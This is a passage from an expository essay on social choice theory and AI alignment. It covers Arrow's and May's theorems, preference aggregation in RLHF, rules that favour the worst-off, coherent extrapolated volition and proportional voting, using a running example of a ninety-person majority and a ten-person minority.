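| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The procedure gives a result whatever rankings people have. | It accepts every list of n rankings. |
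| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, never a cycle. | For all x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x; if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group. | If x ≻ᵢ y for every i, then x ≻ y. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | How the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two. | If every i ranks x and y the same way in two lists, the result ranks x and y the same way in both. |
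| Non-dictatorship | No single person's strict preferences always prevail. | There is no d such that, for every list and all x and y, x ≻_d y implies x ≻ y. |

No procedure meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and two people. Majority voting fails social ordering because it can produce cycles. The Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it, fails independence. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) proves that a procedure meeting the other four conditions but not social ordering will, for some voter rankings, produce a cycle through every option, so that the result contains no overall ranking information.

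### How the proof works

A set of people is decisive if, for any two options, the collective ranking puts one above the other whenever all members of the set do, regardless of what everyone else wants. The whole population is decisive by the Pareto condition. The proof repeatedly narrows this set to a smaller decisive set until only one person is left.

The proof begins by showing that if a group gets its way against everyone else on one pair of options, it is decisive, meaning that it gets its way on every pair. Suppose everyone in a group G prefers a to b, everyone else prefers b to a, and the collective ranking puts a above b. Take two more options, x and y. Let everyone in G rank the four in the order x, a, b, y. Let everyone else rank x above a, b above a, and b above y, and rank x against y however they like. Everyone prefers x to a and b to y, so by the Pareto condition the collective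 ranking puts x above a and b above y. It also puts a above b, because G gets its way on that pair, so by transitivity it puts x above y. By independence, this result can depend only on people's preferences between x and y, and those of the people outside G were left open. G therefore gets its way on x against y whatever everyone else prefers. Similar arguments cover the pairs that include a or b, so G is decisive.

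Any decisive set with two or more members can be divided into two parts, G₁ and G₂. Suppose G₁ ranks the options a, b, c, G₂ ranks them b, c, a, and everyone else ranks them c, a, b, as Anna, Ben and Carla did. Both parts prefer b to c, so b ≻ c. If a ≻ c, then G₁ is decisive, because only its members prefer a to c. Otherwise c ≽ a, so b ≻ a, and G₂ is decisive, because only its members prefer b to a. Either way, a smaller set is decisive, and repeating the division leads to a single person, who is a dictator.

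### The ninety against the ten

The running example has 1,024 possible packages of answers, more than enough for Arrow's theorem to apply. Majority voting over these packages still produces no cycle, because the ninety share a ranking and win every comparison, which makes their ranking the collective one.

A cycle needs at least three different rankings. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), a paper on benchmarking, recalls Amartya Sen's 1966 theorem on when majorities yield a consistent ranking. In one of the patterns Sen identified, any three options include one that nobody likes best. Two blocs have at most two favourites among any three options, so they always fit this pattern.

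Majority voting meets all of Arrow's other conditions if we apply it only to populations in which more than half the people share a ranking. It has no dictator, because any one of the ninety people in the majority could change her mind and be outvoted. But the ten in the minority still lose every time, and none of Arrow's conditions prevents this, since non-dictatorship only stops a single person from always winning.

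In the proof, all 100 people form a decisive set, and when that set is divided into the ninety and the ten, one of the two groups must be decisive about everything. This step doesn't use non-dictatorship, so any procedure that meets the other four conditions gives one of the blocs its complete ranking. A compromise package in which the ninety win nine questions and the ten win one cannot come first, because it is neither bloc's favourite. Together, the four conditions guarantee that one bloc loses every disagreement with the other, so they do not protect a permanent minority.

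Anyone who wants the blocs to share the decisions must therefore relax a condition. Conitzer and colleagues conclude from the research that followed Arrow that a method using only rankings can avoid dictators, oligarchies and people with vetoes only by weakening independence. The Borda count shows how this can help the ten. Suppose, as before, that the ten care far more about the first question than about the other nine together, while the ninety care equally about all ten. A compromise in which the ten win only the first question then ranks above the package in which the ninety win everything. The ninety place the compromise at most ten places lower, so it loses at most 900 points. The ten place it 512 places higher, because they prefer it to every package in which they lose the first question, so it gains 5,120 points.

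If those two packages were the only options, the compromise would lose by 90 votes to 10. The other 1,022 packages provide a rough measure of intensity, but independence rules out using it. As with scaled utilities, a method that uses this measure can give a different result when packages are added or removed.

### May's theorem and repeated loss

Each of the ten questions has only two answers, so Arrow's theorem does not apply when they are taken one at a time, but Kenneth May's 1952 theorem does. May proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options that gives a result for every set of votes and satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Anonymity means that the result stays the same if people swap votes. Neutrality means that the result reverses if everyone reverses their vote. Positive responsiveness means that an option that is tied or ahead wins if it gains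 another supporter.

The proof starts with anonymity, which means that only the number of votes for each answer matters. Neutrality then makes a 50–50 split a tie, because reversing every vote would reverse any other result but leaves the numbers unchanged. Under positive responsiveness, one switched vote breaks the tie, so an answer with 51 votes wins, as does one with 90. A rule that let the ten win by 10 votes to 90 would break one of these conditions. If an answer won with 10 votes, positive responsiveness would require it to win with 90 as well, but neutrality would require it to lose with 90.

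All of May's conditions concern a single vote, so they apply in the same way to the tenth question as to the first, even though the ten have lost nine times by then. Anonymity rules out extra weight for past losers only if we judge each question separately. A rule could give more weight to anyone who has lost nine times and still treat people alike, in the sense that two people who swapped their whole histories would also swap their weights.

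*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) extends the two-option case to AI training, where a sample of people judge a sample of questions. If the sample is large enough for the range of models under consideration, majority vote very probably comes close to the highest attainable population utility. But Qiu defines that utility as the average share of people who agree with the answers, which, like the average win rate, can be high even when the same minority keeps disagreeing.

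### What changes when we can compare people

Arrow's framework excludes information about how much anyone gains or loses. Sen showed in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not by itself avoid Arrow's result. Without a common scale for comparing people, each person's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so for any two options we can assign utility 1 to the one a person prefers and 0 to the other. If the collective ranking of two options may depend only on people's utilities for those two, it can then depend only on who prefers which, and Arrow's proof still applies.

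Arrow's proof fails once we can compare the size of different people's gains and losses. It assumes that if a group wins once against everyone else, it will win whenever the two sides want the same things again. With such comparisons, the ten people in the minority can win a question on which they have a lot at stake and lose another on which they have little, even with the same people on each side.

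Suppose that under the majority's answer to a question, each of the ninety has a welfare of 10 and each of the ten has a welfare of 2. Under the minority's answer, the figures are 9 and 5. Total welfare is then 90 lower for the ninety and 30 higher for the ten, so a rule that adds up welfare chooses the majority's answer. A rule that gives priority to the worst-off chooses the minority's answer, because the worst-off then have 5 instead of 2. Both rules rank any list of options without cycles, follow unanimous preferences and have no dictator.

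Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 that the choice of rule depends on what we can compare between people. They kept an unrestricted domain, strong Pareto, anonymity and a version of independence for utilities. If we can compare the sizes of people's gains but not how well off they are, the only rule left is the equal-weight sum. If we can compare how well off people are but not the sizes of their gains, two more conditions lead to leximin, which compares the worst-off first, then the next worst-off, and so on. The first condition is that people who are indifferent between two options should not affect how those options rank, and the second is a minimal concern for equality. Where both comparisons are possible, as in the example above, the mathematics permits either rule, and a developer must decide on ethical grounds whether 30 units for the ten matter more than 90 for everyone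 else.

### Impossibility claims about alignment

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. He bases this on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. One of them shows that any complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unwelcome implications, such as that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. He does not rely on Arrow's theorem, whose assumptions, he notes, may not apply to AI systems. One of the assumptions he lists, a need for incentive compatibility, belongs to later theorems about strategic voting.

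Eckersley adds that learning the objective from people does not avoid the problem if the result is still a complete ranking. He recommends systems that treat some comparisons as uncertain, which may be wise when a system's decisions affect who will exist. But this doesn't help choose a rule for a fixed group of 100 people, for whom both a sum and priority for the worst-off give complete rankings.

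Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concludes that there is no unique voting rule for training AI systems that treats all annotators equally. This doesn't follow, because majority rule and the Borda count both treat annotators equally, and Arrow's theorem shows only that each breaks one of his conditions. On a yes-or-no question, May's theorem singles out a unique rule. Mishra's list of Arrow's conditions also omits unrestricted domain, and the theorem fails without it, as the two blocs show. Mishra concedes that non-dictatorship is a weak condition, since a process in which two annotators held all the power would satisfy it. A process in which ninety annotators held all the power would also satisfy it.

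Mishra's practical advice, that developers should disclose the rule they use, has better support, because reasonable rules can turn the same feedback into different models. Mishra's other claim, that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible, comes from Sen's theorem that individual rights can conflict with the Pareto condition. In one sense this claim needs no theorem, because when people disagree about a shared yes-or-no question, any answer goes against someone's view.

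*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) goes further and argues from Arrow's theorem that no definition of society's best interest can be coherent, fair and non-dictatorial. But an equal-weight sum of comparable utilities is coherent and has no dictator. Someone may object on moral grounds that it is unfair to the ten, but Arrow's theorem does not establish that.

It is also unclear whether a theorem about elections applies to RLHF. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists the main differences. Instead of a fixed set of candidates, annotators see a small sample from an unlimited range of prompts and answers. Voters are usually assumed to rank every candidate, but each annotator compares only a few pairs, and the annotators may not represent the population. RLHF also has to produce a function that scores answers nobody has judged, rather than a single winner.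 Researchers therefore evaluate a reward model by how well it generalises, as well as by the principles it respects. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points to the related obstacle that the real alternatives are settings of a model's many parameters, not a list of separate options.

Dai and Fleisig call it naive to infer from Arrow that democracy based on direct public input is untenable, because which conditions are desirable depends on the decision. Adapting the conditions can also change them substantially, as their own attempt shows. In an election, a Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a one-to-one majority vote. In their version for reward models, one answer should score higher than another if its average reward across the population is higher by more than a set margin. They say this captures majority preference,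 but an average also reflects strength of feeling, so it can favour ten people who care a great deal over ninety who care a little.

### How likely cycles are among annotators

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if there are no ties, a reward model's scores can agree with every majority verdict exactly when the verdicts contain no Condorcet cycle. For three answers, they estimate by simulation that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. They also prove that, with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

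The proof assumes that each annotator draws a ranking independently from the same distribution. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. In the more general version, each answer has a weight within fixed limits, and an annotator fills in her ranking from the top, choosing each next answer with a probability proportional to its weight. Neither version includes a lasting bloc of annotators. If ninety annotators share one ranking and ten share the opposite one, there can be no cycle, however many answers there are. Even where the assumptions hold, a single cycle among thousands of answers satisfies the theorem, so the result does not show how many comparisons a reward model would get wrong.

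*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) mistakenly describes this as a result about a growing pool of annotators. For a fixed set of answers with unequal weights, adding annotators makes cycles rarer. For example, if three answers have weights of 4, 2 and 1, each annotator prefers the first to the second with probability 2/3, the second to the third with probability 2/3, and the first to the third with probability 4/5. With thousands of annotators, the majorities will almost certainly follow that order.

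Dong and colleagues analyze how well scores can fit the size of each majority. In the standard model, the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds that people prefer one to the other, and these differences must add up to zero around a loop of answers. If three answers form a loop in which each beats the next by two to one, the log-odds add up to about 2.1, so no scores fit. On three real preference datasets, this misfit increased as the reward model's representation distinguished more finely between answers.

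Fixed blocs produce no cycle, but a reward model still cannot fit their preferences exactly. Suppose the ninety rank three answers A, B, C and the ten rank them C, B, A. Every comparison splits 90 to 10, or log-odds of about 2.2. If A's reward is 2.2 above B's and B's is 2.2 above C's, then A's should be 4.4 above C's, but the data again give 2.2. The model can put the answers in the majority's order, but it cannot reproduce the minority's share in all three comparisons.

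Liu and colleagues see more hope for minorities in Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer to those of any rival model, without first reducing preferences to scores. Under their assumptions, it becomes very likely as the number of answers grows that no answer is a Condorcet winner, and the best strategy is then to mix several answers. Halpern and colleagues explain that for a single prompt, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, which puts all its probability on a Condorcet winner if one exists. But the ninety's favourite answer is always a Condorcet winner, so a model trained this way would give it every time.

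## Giving extra weight to those who lose most

If a majority of ninety and a minority of ten care equally about every question, a plain sum of utilities decides every question in the majority's favor. One remedy is to give more weight to gains for people who have less. In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson, studying income inequality, described a family of rules that differ in how much extra weight they give. The family includes the plain sum, which gives none, as well as the Nash product and maximin.

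### From the sum to maximin

Suppose everyone's utility is zero or more, and choose a number ρ (rho) for how strongly the rule should resist inequality. The isoelastic rule picks the option with the highest value of

W = [u₁^(1−ρ) + u₂^(1−ρ) + … + uₙ^(1−ρ)] / (1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0, the rule is the plain sum of people's utilities. At ρ = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the sum of the logarithms of utilities replaces it. This gives the same ranking as the Nash product, which multiplies everyone's utilities together and is named after John Nash, who published his theory of bargaining in 1950. As ρ grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin, which considers only the worst-off. A small gain for someone with half as much utility as another person counts 2^ρ times as much as the same gain for that other person, which is twice as much at ρ = 1 and four times as much at ρ = 2.

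Suppose the system answers one of the ten questions by a weighted draw, giving the majority's answer with probability p. If each person's utility is her chance of getting the answer she prefers, it is p for each of the ninety and 1 − p for each of the ten. Shifting a little probability to the minority's answer lowers W in proportion to 90 × p^(−ρ), through the majority's loss, and raises it in proportion to 10 × (1 − p)^(−ρ), through the minority's gain. W is highest when these two effects are equal, which makes the odds on the majority's answer, p/(1 − p), equal to 9^(1/ρ).

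| ρ | Rule | Chance of the majority's answer | Chance of the minority's answer | Average chance of getting one's way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sum | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| 0.5 | | 98.8% | 1.2% | 89% |
| 1 | Nash product | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| 2 | | 75% | 25% | 70% |
| 5 | | 61% | 39% | 59% |
| ∞ | Maximin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The Nash product gives each group a chance of getting its way equal to its share of the population, as if the system picked one person at random and followed her wishes. Maximin does not depend on group size, so even a single dissenter among a billion people would get a 50% chance.

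These figures come from applying each rule before the draw. After the draw, one group has 1 and the other has 0, so the product and the lowest utility are both zero whichever group won, and both rules rank the two outcomes equally. The rules therefore help the ten on a single question only if a chance of winning is itself worth something, which was Diamond's point against Harsanyi. A developer who applies the rules to chances gives up the independence axiom. Applying them to final outcomes instead may go against everyone's wishes.

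The mathematics does not determine ρ. In the earlier example, the minority's answer raises the welfare of each of the ten from 2 to 5 and lowers that of each of the ninety from 10 to 9. The Nash product narrowly favours the majority's answer, as the sum does, but the minority's answer ranks higher once ρ exceeds about 1.03. Experiments can show which rule people choose, but a developer would still need a reason to defer to them.

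John Rawls gave the best-known argument for the maximin end of the range. Like Harsanyi, he imagined people choosing for a society without knowing their place in it, but he held that they would design its basic institutions to make the worst position as good as possible. Harsanyi answered in 1975 that no sensible person decides this way, because it would mean turning down a far better job in another city in case the flight there crashed. Rawls could reply that choosing the terms of one's whole life without knowing the odds is different from deciding whether to take a flight. That reply is stronger for a system that governs people's basic freedoms than for one that sets the tone of their emails.

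### Exaggeration and splitting

Summing utilities requires a common unit across people, and maximin requires comparisons of who is worse off than whom. The Nash product requires a zero point for each person, but neither a common unit nor those comparisons. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every product by the same factor, so her unit makes no difference. For other values of ρ above zero, the isoelastic rule requires both a common unit and a meaningful zero.

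*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) analyses how to train one model on comparisons from several parties whose preferences conflict. In its opening example, half the population values three answers A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Comparisons pooled from both halves show no difference between the answers, which also tie on total value. If the developers record which party made each comparison and learn separate rewards for each half, both the Nash product and maximin select B, the compromise. Such results can depend heavily on where each party's zero point is set.

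Suppose the split is 90 to 10 instead, and the system must pick one answer without a draw. The Nash product still selects B, because A gives ten people a utility of 0 and a single zero makes the product zero. But if A were worth 0.01 to each of the ten, the product would favour A by a factor of more than ten billion. A zero therefore works as a veto, so a developer who uses this rule has to decide carefully what counts as zero.

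People can exploit these sensitivities by exaggerating their losses. Suppose each of the ten actually values winning a question at 1 and losing it at 0, but they all report losing as −1 or −9. The table shows the chance that the majority's answer is chosen if the ninety report honestly.

| Rule | Honest report | Losing reported as −1 | Losing reported as −9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100% | 100% | 0% |
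| Nash product, one fixed zero for everyone | 90% | 45% | 9% |
| Nash product, zero set at each person's losing outcome | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Maximin | 50% | 33% | 9% |

Under the sum, exaggeration changes nothing until the ten claim more than nine times the stake of the ninety, and then it reverses the result completely. Maximin and the fixed-zero product reward even modest exaggeration. Resetting the zero to each person's losing outcome removes the incentive, but it also hides the difference between a group that loses a convenience and one that loses its livelihood. If the ninety retaliate by reporting −1 as well, maximin returns to an even chance, and the fixed-zero product cannot select a draw because none leaves both groups above zero. Zhong and colleagues assume honest feedback, and they acknowledge later work by Kleine Buening and others showing that rules like theirs can reward misreporting.

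A minority can also gain influence by splitting into factions. This achieves nothing under the sum or the Nash product if the rule counts individuals, but many methods count groups. If each group counts once, the Nash product gives the ninety and the ten an even chance. If the ten then register as two groups of five with the same wishes, the chance of the majority's answer drops to a third, and under a sum over groups the minority's answer wins. Splitting this way doesn't change the result under maximin, since two groups with the same wishes are equally badly off. But maximin has a different weakness when a question has many possible answers. If each of the ten insists on an answer of her own, there are eleven camps, and maximin gives each an equal chance. The ninety then get their way 9% of the time, compared with 90% under a Nash product that counts individuals.

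### When the losers want to hurt someone

The main objection to giving losers extra weight is that the rules so far respond to how much people lose, regardless of what they wanted. Suppose five of the 100 people want the system to help them harass the other ninety-five, who all object. If utility is again the chance of getting one's way, the sum never allows the harassment, the Nash product allows it 5% of the time, the rule with ρ = 2 about 19% of the time, and maximin half the time. The five lose every vote on the matter, just as the ten do, so these figures don't distinguish a minority that is persecuted from one that is prevented from persecuting others.

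Measuring welfare instead of wishes helps somewhat. If harassment lowers its victims' welfare from 10 to 2, and forgoing it lowers the welfare of the five from 10 to 9, then maximin forbids it. But the five might hate their victims so much that their own welfare is 1 unless they can harass them. Maximin would then permit the harassment, because the worst-off people would be at 2 instead of 1. Rawls avoided this by applying maximin to rights, opportunities and income, and he denied that anyone has a claim to the pleasure of seeing others treated worse. Researchers who have trained language models with maximin applied it to learned rewards, which are closer to wishes.

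Maximizing the sum also fails to protect people when the hostile group is large. Suppose the ten are humiliated, and each of the ninety gains 1 unit of enjoyment while each of the ten loses 8. The sum rises by 10, so maximizing it permits the humiliation, whereas maximin forbids it. Raising ρ therefore protects a minority from a spiteful majority but exposes everyone to a spiteful minority.

### Deciding which preferences to count

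Harsanyi's own answer, in a 1977 essay, was to exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the utilities that society adds up. He based his theory on goodwill towards others, and he thought that goodwill towards one person could not oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else. A hostile person's other preferences, such as those for food, safety and company, still count as much as anyone's.

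In the same decade, Ronald Dworkin drew a different line, between personal preferences about one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities and external preferences about how these go to other people. He argued that counting external preferences gives some people more than one vote. If a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and people who never swim vote for the pool because they admire athletes, the swimmers' wishes count double. Counting racist preferences has the reverse effect, because the wishes of the people they target then count for less than one vote.

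Dworkin's test has an advantage over Harsanyi's because nobody has to judge which motives are wicked. But it removes generous preferences as well as hateful ones, and most moral conviction with them. If the ten think it wrong for the system to help anyone with a certain act, their preference concerns what happens to other people, so a strict version of the test would discard it. It would also discard the ninety's view that everybody should be free to get such help. Only each person's interest in using the feature herself would still count, and since the ten have no such interest, a test designed to protect minorities would settle the question against them. Dworkin also thought that voting could not separate the two kinds of preference in practice, because they are often mixed in one person's mind, and he offered this as a reason for individual rights.

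In a 1986 essay on "laundering" preferences, Robert Goodin compared filtering the results of a collective decision, as rights do, with filtering the preferences that go into it. He defended filtering preferences, arguing in part that people do much of it themselves. They have desires they would rather not have, and they suppress many of these when they must defend a position in public. This kind of filtering is easier to justify to the people affected than having an outsider exclude their preferences, but people have little reason to suppress their bigotry when those around them share it.

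All three proposals need someone to decide what counts as hostile, external or unfit for public defence, and majorities have often described the minorities they mistreated as the hostile party. Tacitus reports that Nero's Christian victims were convicted less of arson than of hatred of the human race, and he himself accused the Jews of hating all other peoples as enemies. A developer who trained a filter on most people's judgements of hostility could repeat the error at scale. The ninety may see the ten's refusal to accept a practice as malice towards those who engage in it, but will probably describe any wish of their own to reform the ten as concern. Zhong and colleagues do not address this problem, because their mathematics takes the set of admissible preferences as given.

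### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed as the goal for a superintelligent AI system, would leave this decision to improved versions of the people concerned. The system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where those predicted wishes agree.

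Yudkowsky's simplest case is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. A helpful system gives him box B. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. The system therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This resembles Goodin's laundering, except that the system predicts what Fred would want and applies his own standards. Yudkowsky considers building in compassion and leaving out hatred from the start, but he objects that the programmers' belief in compassion is itself a human judgement, which the extrapolation should find without their help.

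Yudkowsky treats disagreement as a matter of degree. He gives agreement more weight when people hold it strongly and consistently, so a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might yield to a strong and clear one of 10%. He also thinks blocking an action should take less agreement than bringing about a specific outcome. Both ideas favour the minority, especially when it wants to stop something. But he gives no formula for comparing the strength of different people's wishes, so the problem of interpersonal comparison remains.

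Yudkowsky also withdraws the guarantee in the same document. He came to think that a built-in requirement to compromise might be impossible to remove later, since people would have to compromise about removing it. He therefore demoted his rules about agreement to features that humanity might adopt afterwards, and suggested that a sufficiently strong win should be enough to rewrite the procedure entirely. He accepts that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent bloc and 20% another, the larger might vote to disenfranchise the smaller, which he calls "a real possibility".

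Yudkowsky declined to write in a bill of rights, even when a reader pressed him. He argued that doing so would impose the programmers' morality on everyone, and that if he drafted ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes would produce a bill of rights anyway. He also rejected giving each person a separate volition to live by from the outset, because he thought a collective procedure could later choose an individual one, but not the reverse. He was willing to consider one safeguard, a "Last Judge", a person who would inspect the predicted outcome and could stop the system but not edit its plans.

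Extrapolation should resolve a dispute between the ninety and the ten if it is about facts or rests on confusion. If both groups would keep their moral views after learning everything relevant, the disagreement remains, and the proposal has no settled rule for handling it.

A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, addresses the fear that 90% of people might, even on reflection, approve of creating artificial people and hurting them. It suggests letting extrapolated versions of the project's contributors approve or reject the overall result. If they reject it, the system repeats the extrapolation, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. If they reject the second result too, the system shuts down. The justification is that someone who would override others without a thought cannot complain when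 they override him. This is close to Harsanyi's exclusion, with a more definite test, but it lets the contributors make the final decision. If they all come from the 90%, the other 10% have no part in either vote.

### Cederborg's argument about bargaining

Arbital also points to a parliament as a way to resolve disagreements that remain after extrapolation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this kind of parliament in 2009 for people torn between moral theories. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain before a vote. They must bargain as if the winner will be drawn at random, with each option's probability equal to its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. A small group can then trade influence on issues it cares little about for influence on the issues it cares about most. Arbital gives the example of vegans, who could win protection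 for animals because few other people would gain much from harming animals.

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a 2023 LessWrong post, Thomas Cederborg argues that the same arrangement could be catastrophic. Suppose a few fanatics sincerely believe everybody else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment an AI system could devise. Their delegates will vote for that punishment unless they get something better in exchange. The other delegates must treat even a few such votes as a real chance of the worst outcome, so they will agree to a lesser punishment to avoid it. That lesser punishment can still be horrific if the system can devise something far worse.

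Yudkowsky accepted the argument in a note he added to the Arbital account in 2023. In his example, 99 people value a good future at 1, an empty one at 0 and hell at −100, while one person wants hell for the rest. If one person were drawn at random to decide the outcome, the 99 could expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, so they would prefer an empty future to the draw. If the hostile person wants exactly the opposite of what they want, no agreement can improve on the draw for both sides, and the 99 end up at −0.01 whatever bargaining rule the parliament uses. If he wants other things too, the 99 may lose less. Cederborg describes a man who would give up his wish to punish people in return for extra resources, and who can demand more resources the more hateful he is.

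In the discussion under his post, Cederborg imagines two animal rights activists who make identical arguments in public. One opposes suffering. The other learns that well-informed people would still eat meat and wants them punished. The effect would give the second activist far more influence in the parliament, so the demands of a moral minority like the ten might come to reflect its most vindictive members.

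Several commenters in that discussion answered him. One thought that true fanatics are rare and their votes would count for little, but rarity only means that hell has to be worse for the threat to work. A hostile share q of the population can bring everyone else's expected value down to zero if hell is (1 − q)/q times as bad as the good future is good, which is 99 times for one person in a hundred and 999,999 times for one in a million. The same commenter's better point was that future minds might be capable of about as much happiness as suffering. Hell would then be worth −1, the draw would be worth 0.98 to the other 99 people in a group of a hundred, and the hostile person could extract very little.

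The commenter also guessed that, after full reflection, nobody would still want others to be tortured forever. Cederborg replied that the parliament would give the most influence to the people whose wish to do harm was most stable, whether or not they were religious. Nobody can currently check how many such people there would be.

Another objection was that a well-designed procedure should never reward threats. That makes sense against bluffers, who threaten in order to gain something, but Cederborg's fanatics would want the punishment even if nobody offered them anything. Another proposal would let people delete all knowledge of their existence from others' minds and forbid any outcome in which someone has to exist without consenting. Cederborg answers that the fanatics' demand is a general principle about heretics, so forgetting particular heretics would not satisfy it.

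Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use a random draw as the starting point for bargaining. But the ten get their bargaining power from that draw. Without it, as Cederborg himself notes, any solid majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

Cederborg proposes keeping the parliament but restricting what the delegates may bargain for. The system would ignore any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for her well-being or she would approve of counting it. This would remove the fanatics' wish to punish, and the leverage it gives them, before the bargaining began. Unlike Dworkin's test, this one would still count a mother's hopes for her child. Cederborg thinks a safe system must give each person influence over which preferences about her it adopts, but he considers this far from sufficient and concedes that it will often be unclear whether a design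 gives people that influence. The exception for well-being is also broader than it seems. An inquisitor who tortured heretics to save their souls would have claimed it, and so could ninety people who sincerely believe that the ten would be happier living as the majority does.

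## Giving a minority its share over many decisions

The rules that favour the worst-off need a measure of how much people gain or lose, which a hostile or dishonest group can exploit. Proportionality needs no such measure. A group of ten people in a hundred should settle about one decision in ten, or its answer should have a 10% chance each time, however much its members have at stake. The Nash product gives the same 10% when utility is a person's chance of getting her way, but the methods below need only people's preferences.

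### Drawing one person at random

Random dictatorship draws one person at random and adopts that person's first choice, so the minority's answer has a 10% chance of being chosen on each of the ten questions. With a separate draw for each question, the minority wins one question on average but has a 35% chance of winning none. With a single draw for all ten questions, it has a 10% chance of winning them all and a 90% chance of winning none.

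The great advantage of random dictatorship is that no voter can gain by misreporting her preferences. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it decides the result, so no one has a reason to name anything but her true favourite. In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that, with three or more possible results, any rule that leaves nothing to chance either has a dictator or sometimes lets voters gain by misreporting. The economist Mark Satterthwaite proved the same independently. In 1977 Gibbard showed that, even among rules that use chance, random dictatorship is the only one based on rankings of three or more options that treats people alike, never picks an option when everyone prefers another, and never lets voters gain by misreporting.

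On a single yes-or-no question, majority voting protects against dishonest voting just as well as a random draw does, so Gibbard's result gives no reason to prefer the draw. The result does apply when people rank whole packages of answers, but then the rule makes one draw for the whole package, and the minority gets nothing nine times in ten.

The draw gives people no reason to lie, but it ignores everything below a person's first choice. Suppose each of 100 people has a different favourite, worth 1 to her and 0 to everyone else, and all of them value one compromise at 0.9. Random dictatorship never picks the compromise, so each person can expect only 0.01 from the draw when all of them could have had 0.9. A milder version of this waste occurs in the running example if, as before, each of the ten has 0.91 at stake on the first question and the ninety spread their stakes evenly. The draw gives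 each of the ninety an expected 0.9 and each of the ten an expected 0.1. If the ten won the first question and lost the rest, the ninety would still have 0.9 each and the ten would have 0.91 each.

A draw also gives every outlier a chance of winning. If one person in a hundred wants something the other ninety-nine find intolerable, that person has a 63% chance of getting it at least once in a hundred draws.

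### Choosing a proportional set

A minority can get its share without relying on luck when people choose several things at once. Suppose the 100 people must pick ten principles for an AI system from a list of forty. If each person votes for ten and the most popular ten win, the ninety can still choose all ten.

In 1984 the philosopher Michael Dummett proposed a guarantee for what he called solid coalitions. A solid coalition is a group whose members all rank the same set of options above all others, though they may disagree about the order within the set. When n people choose k options, a solid coalition is entitled to one option from its set for every n/k members, as long as the set contains enough options. If 100 people choose ten principles, n/k is ten, so a solid coalition of ten people is entitled to one principle and a solid coalition of ninety is entitled to nine.

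This guarantee lapses if even one of the ten ranks a single outside principle above one of the group's own, because the group is then no longer solid for that set. Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, repair it so that the group loses at most one place for each outside option that disrupts its agreement. They also prove that no uniformly smaller loss can always be guaranteed. A group of thirty with one such disruption is still guaranteed two of its three principles. But a group of ten is guaranteed only one to begin with, so the repair does little for a minority that barely meets the threshold.

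Justified representation is a similar idea for ballots on which people mark every option they approve of. If at least n/k people all approve of the same option, at least one of them must approve of something in the chosen set. In the example, if ten people approve of the same principle, at least one of them must approve of a chosen principle. The condition is weak because one satisfied member is enough, and because a group of fifty has no stronger claim than a group of ten.

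### Taking turns

Many decisions arrive one at a time, so a group can't make them all together. In 2020 the computer scientist Martin Lackner introduced perpetual voting, in which the same people vote repeatedly and the rule takes past results into account. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) gives the example of friends who choose an outing each week without knowing what they will want the week after. Lackner's basic requirement, simple proportionality, is that if each friend always approves of the same single option, each option should win in proportion to its number of supporters. He also studied dry spells, or how many times in a row someone can lose.

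A rule based on credits can give a minority its share of decisions. Everyone gains one credit before each vote. The answer whose supporters hold the most credits in total wins, and those supporters then lose 100 credits, split equally among them. Balances can fall below zero. The table gives each group's total just before each vote and assumes that the ninety win ties.

| Round | Credits of the ninety | Credits of the ten | Winner |
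|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | Majority |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | Majority |
| 3 | 70 | 30 | Majority |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | Majority |
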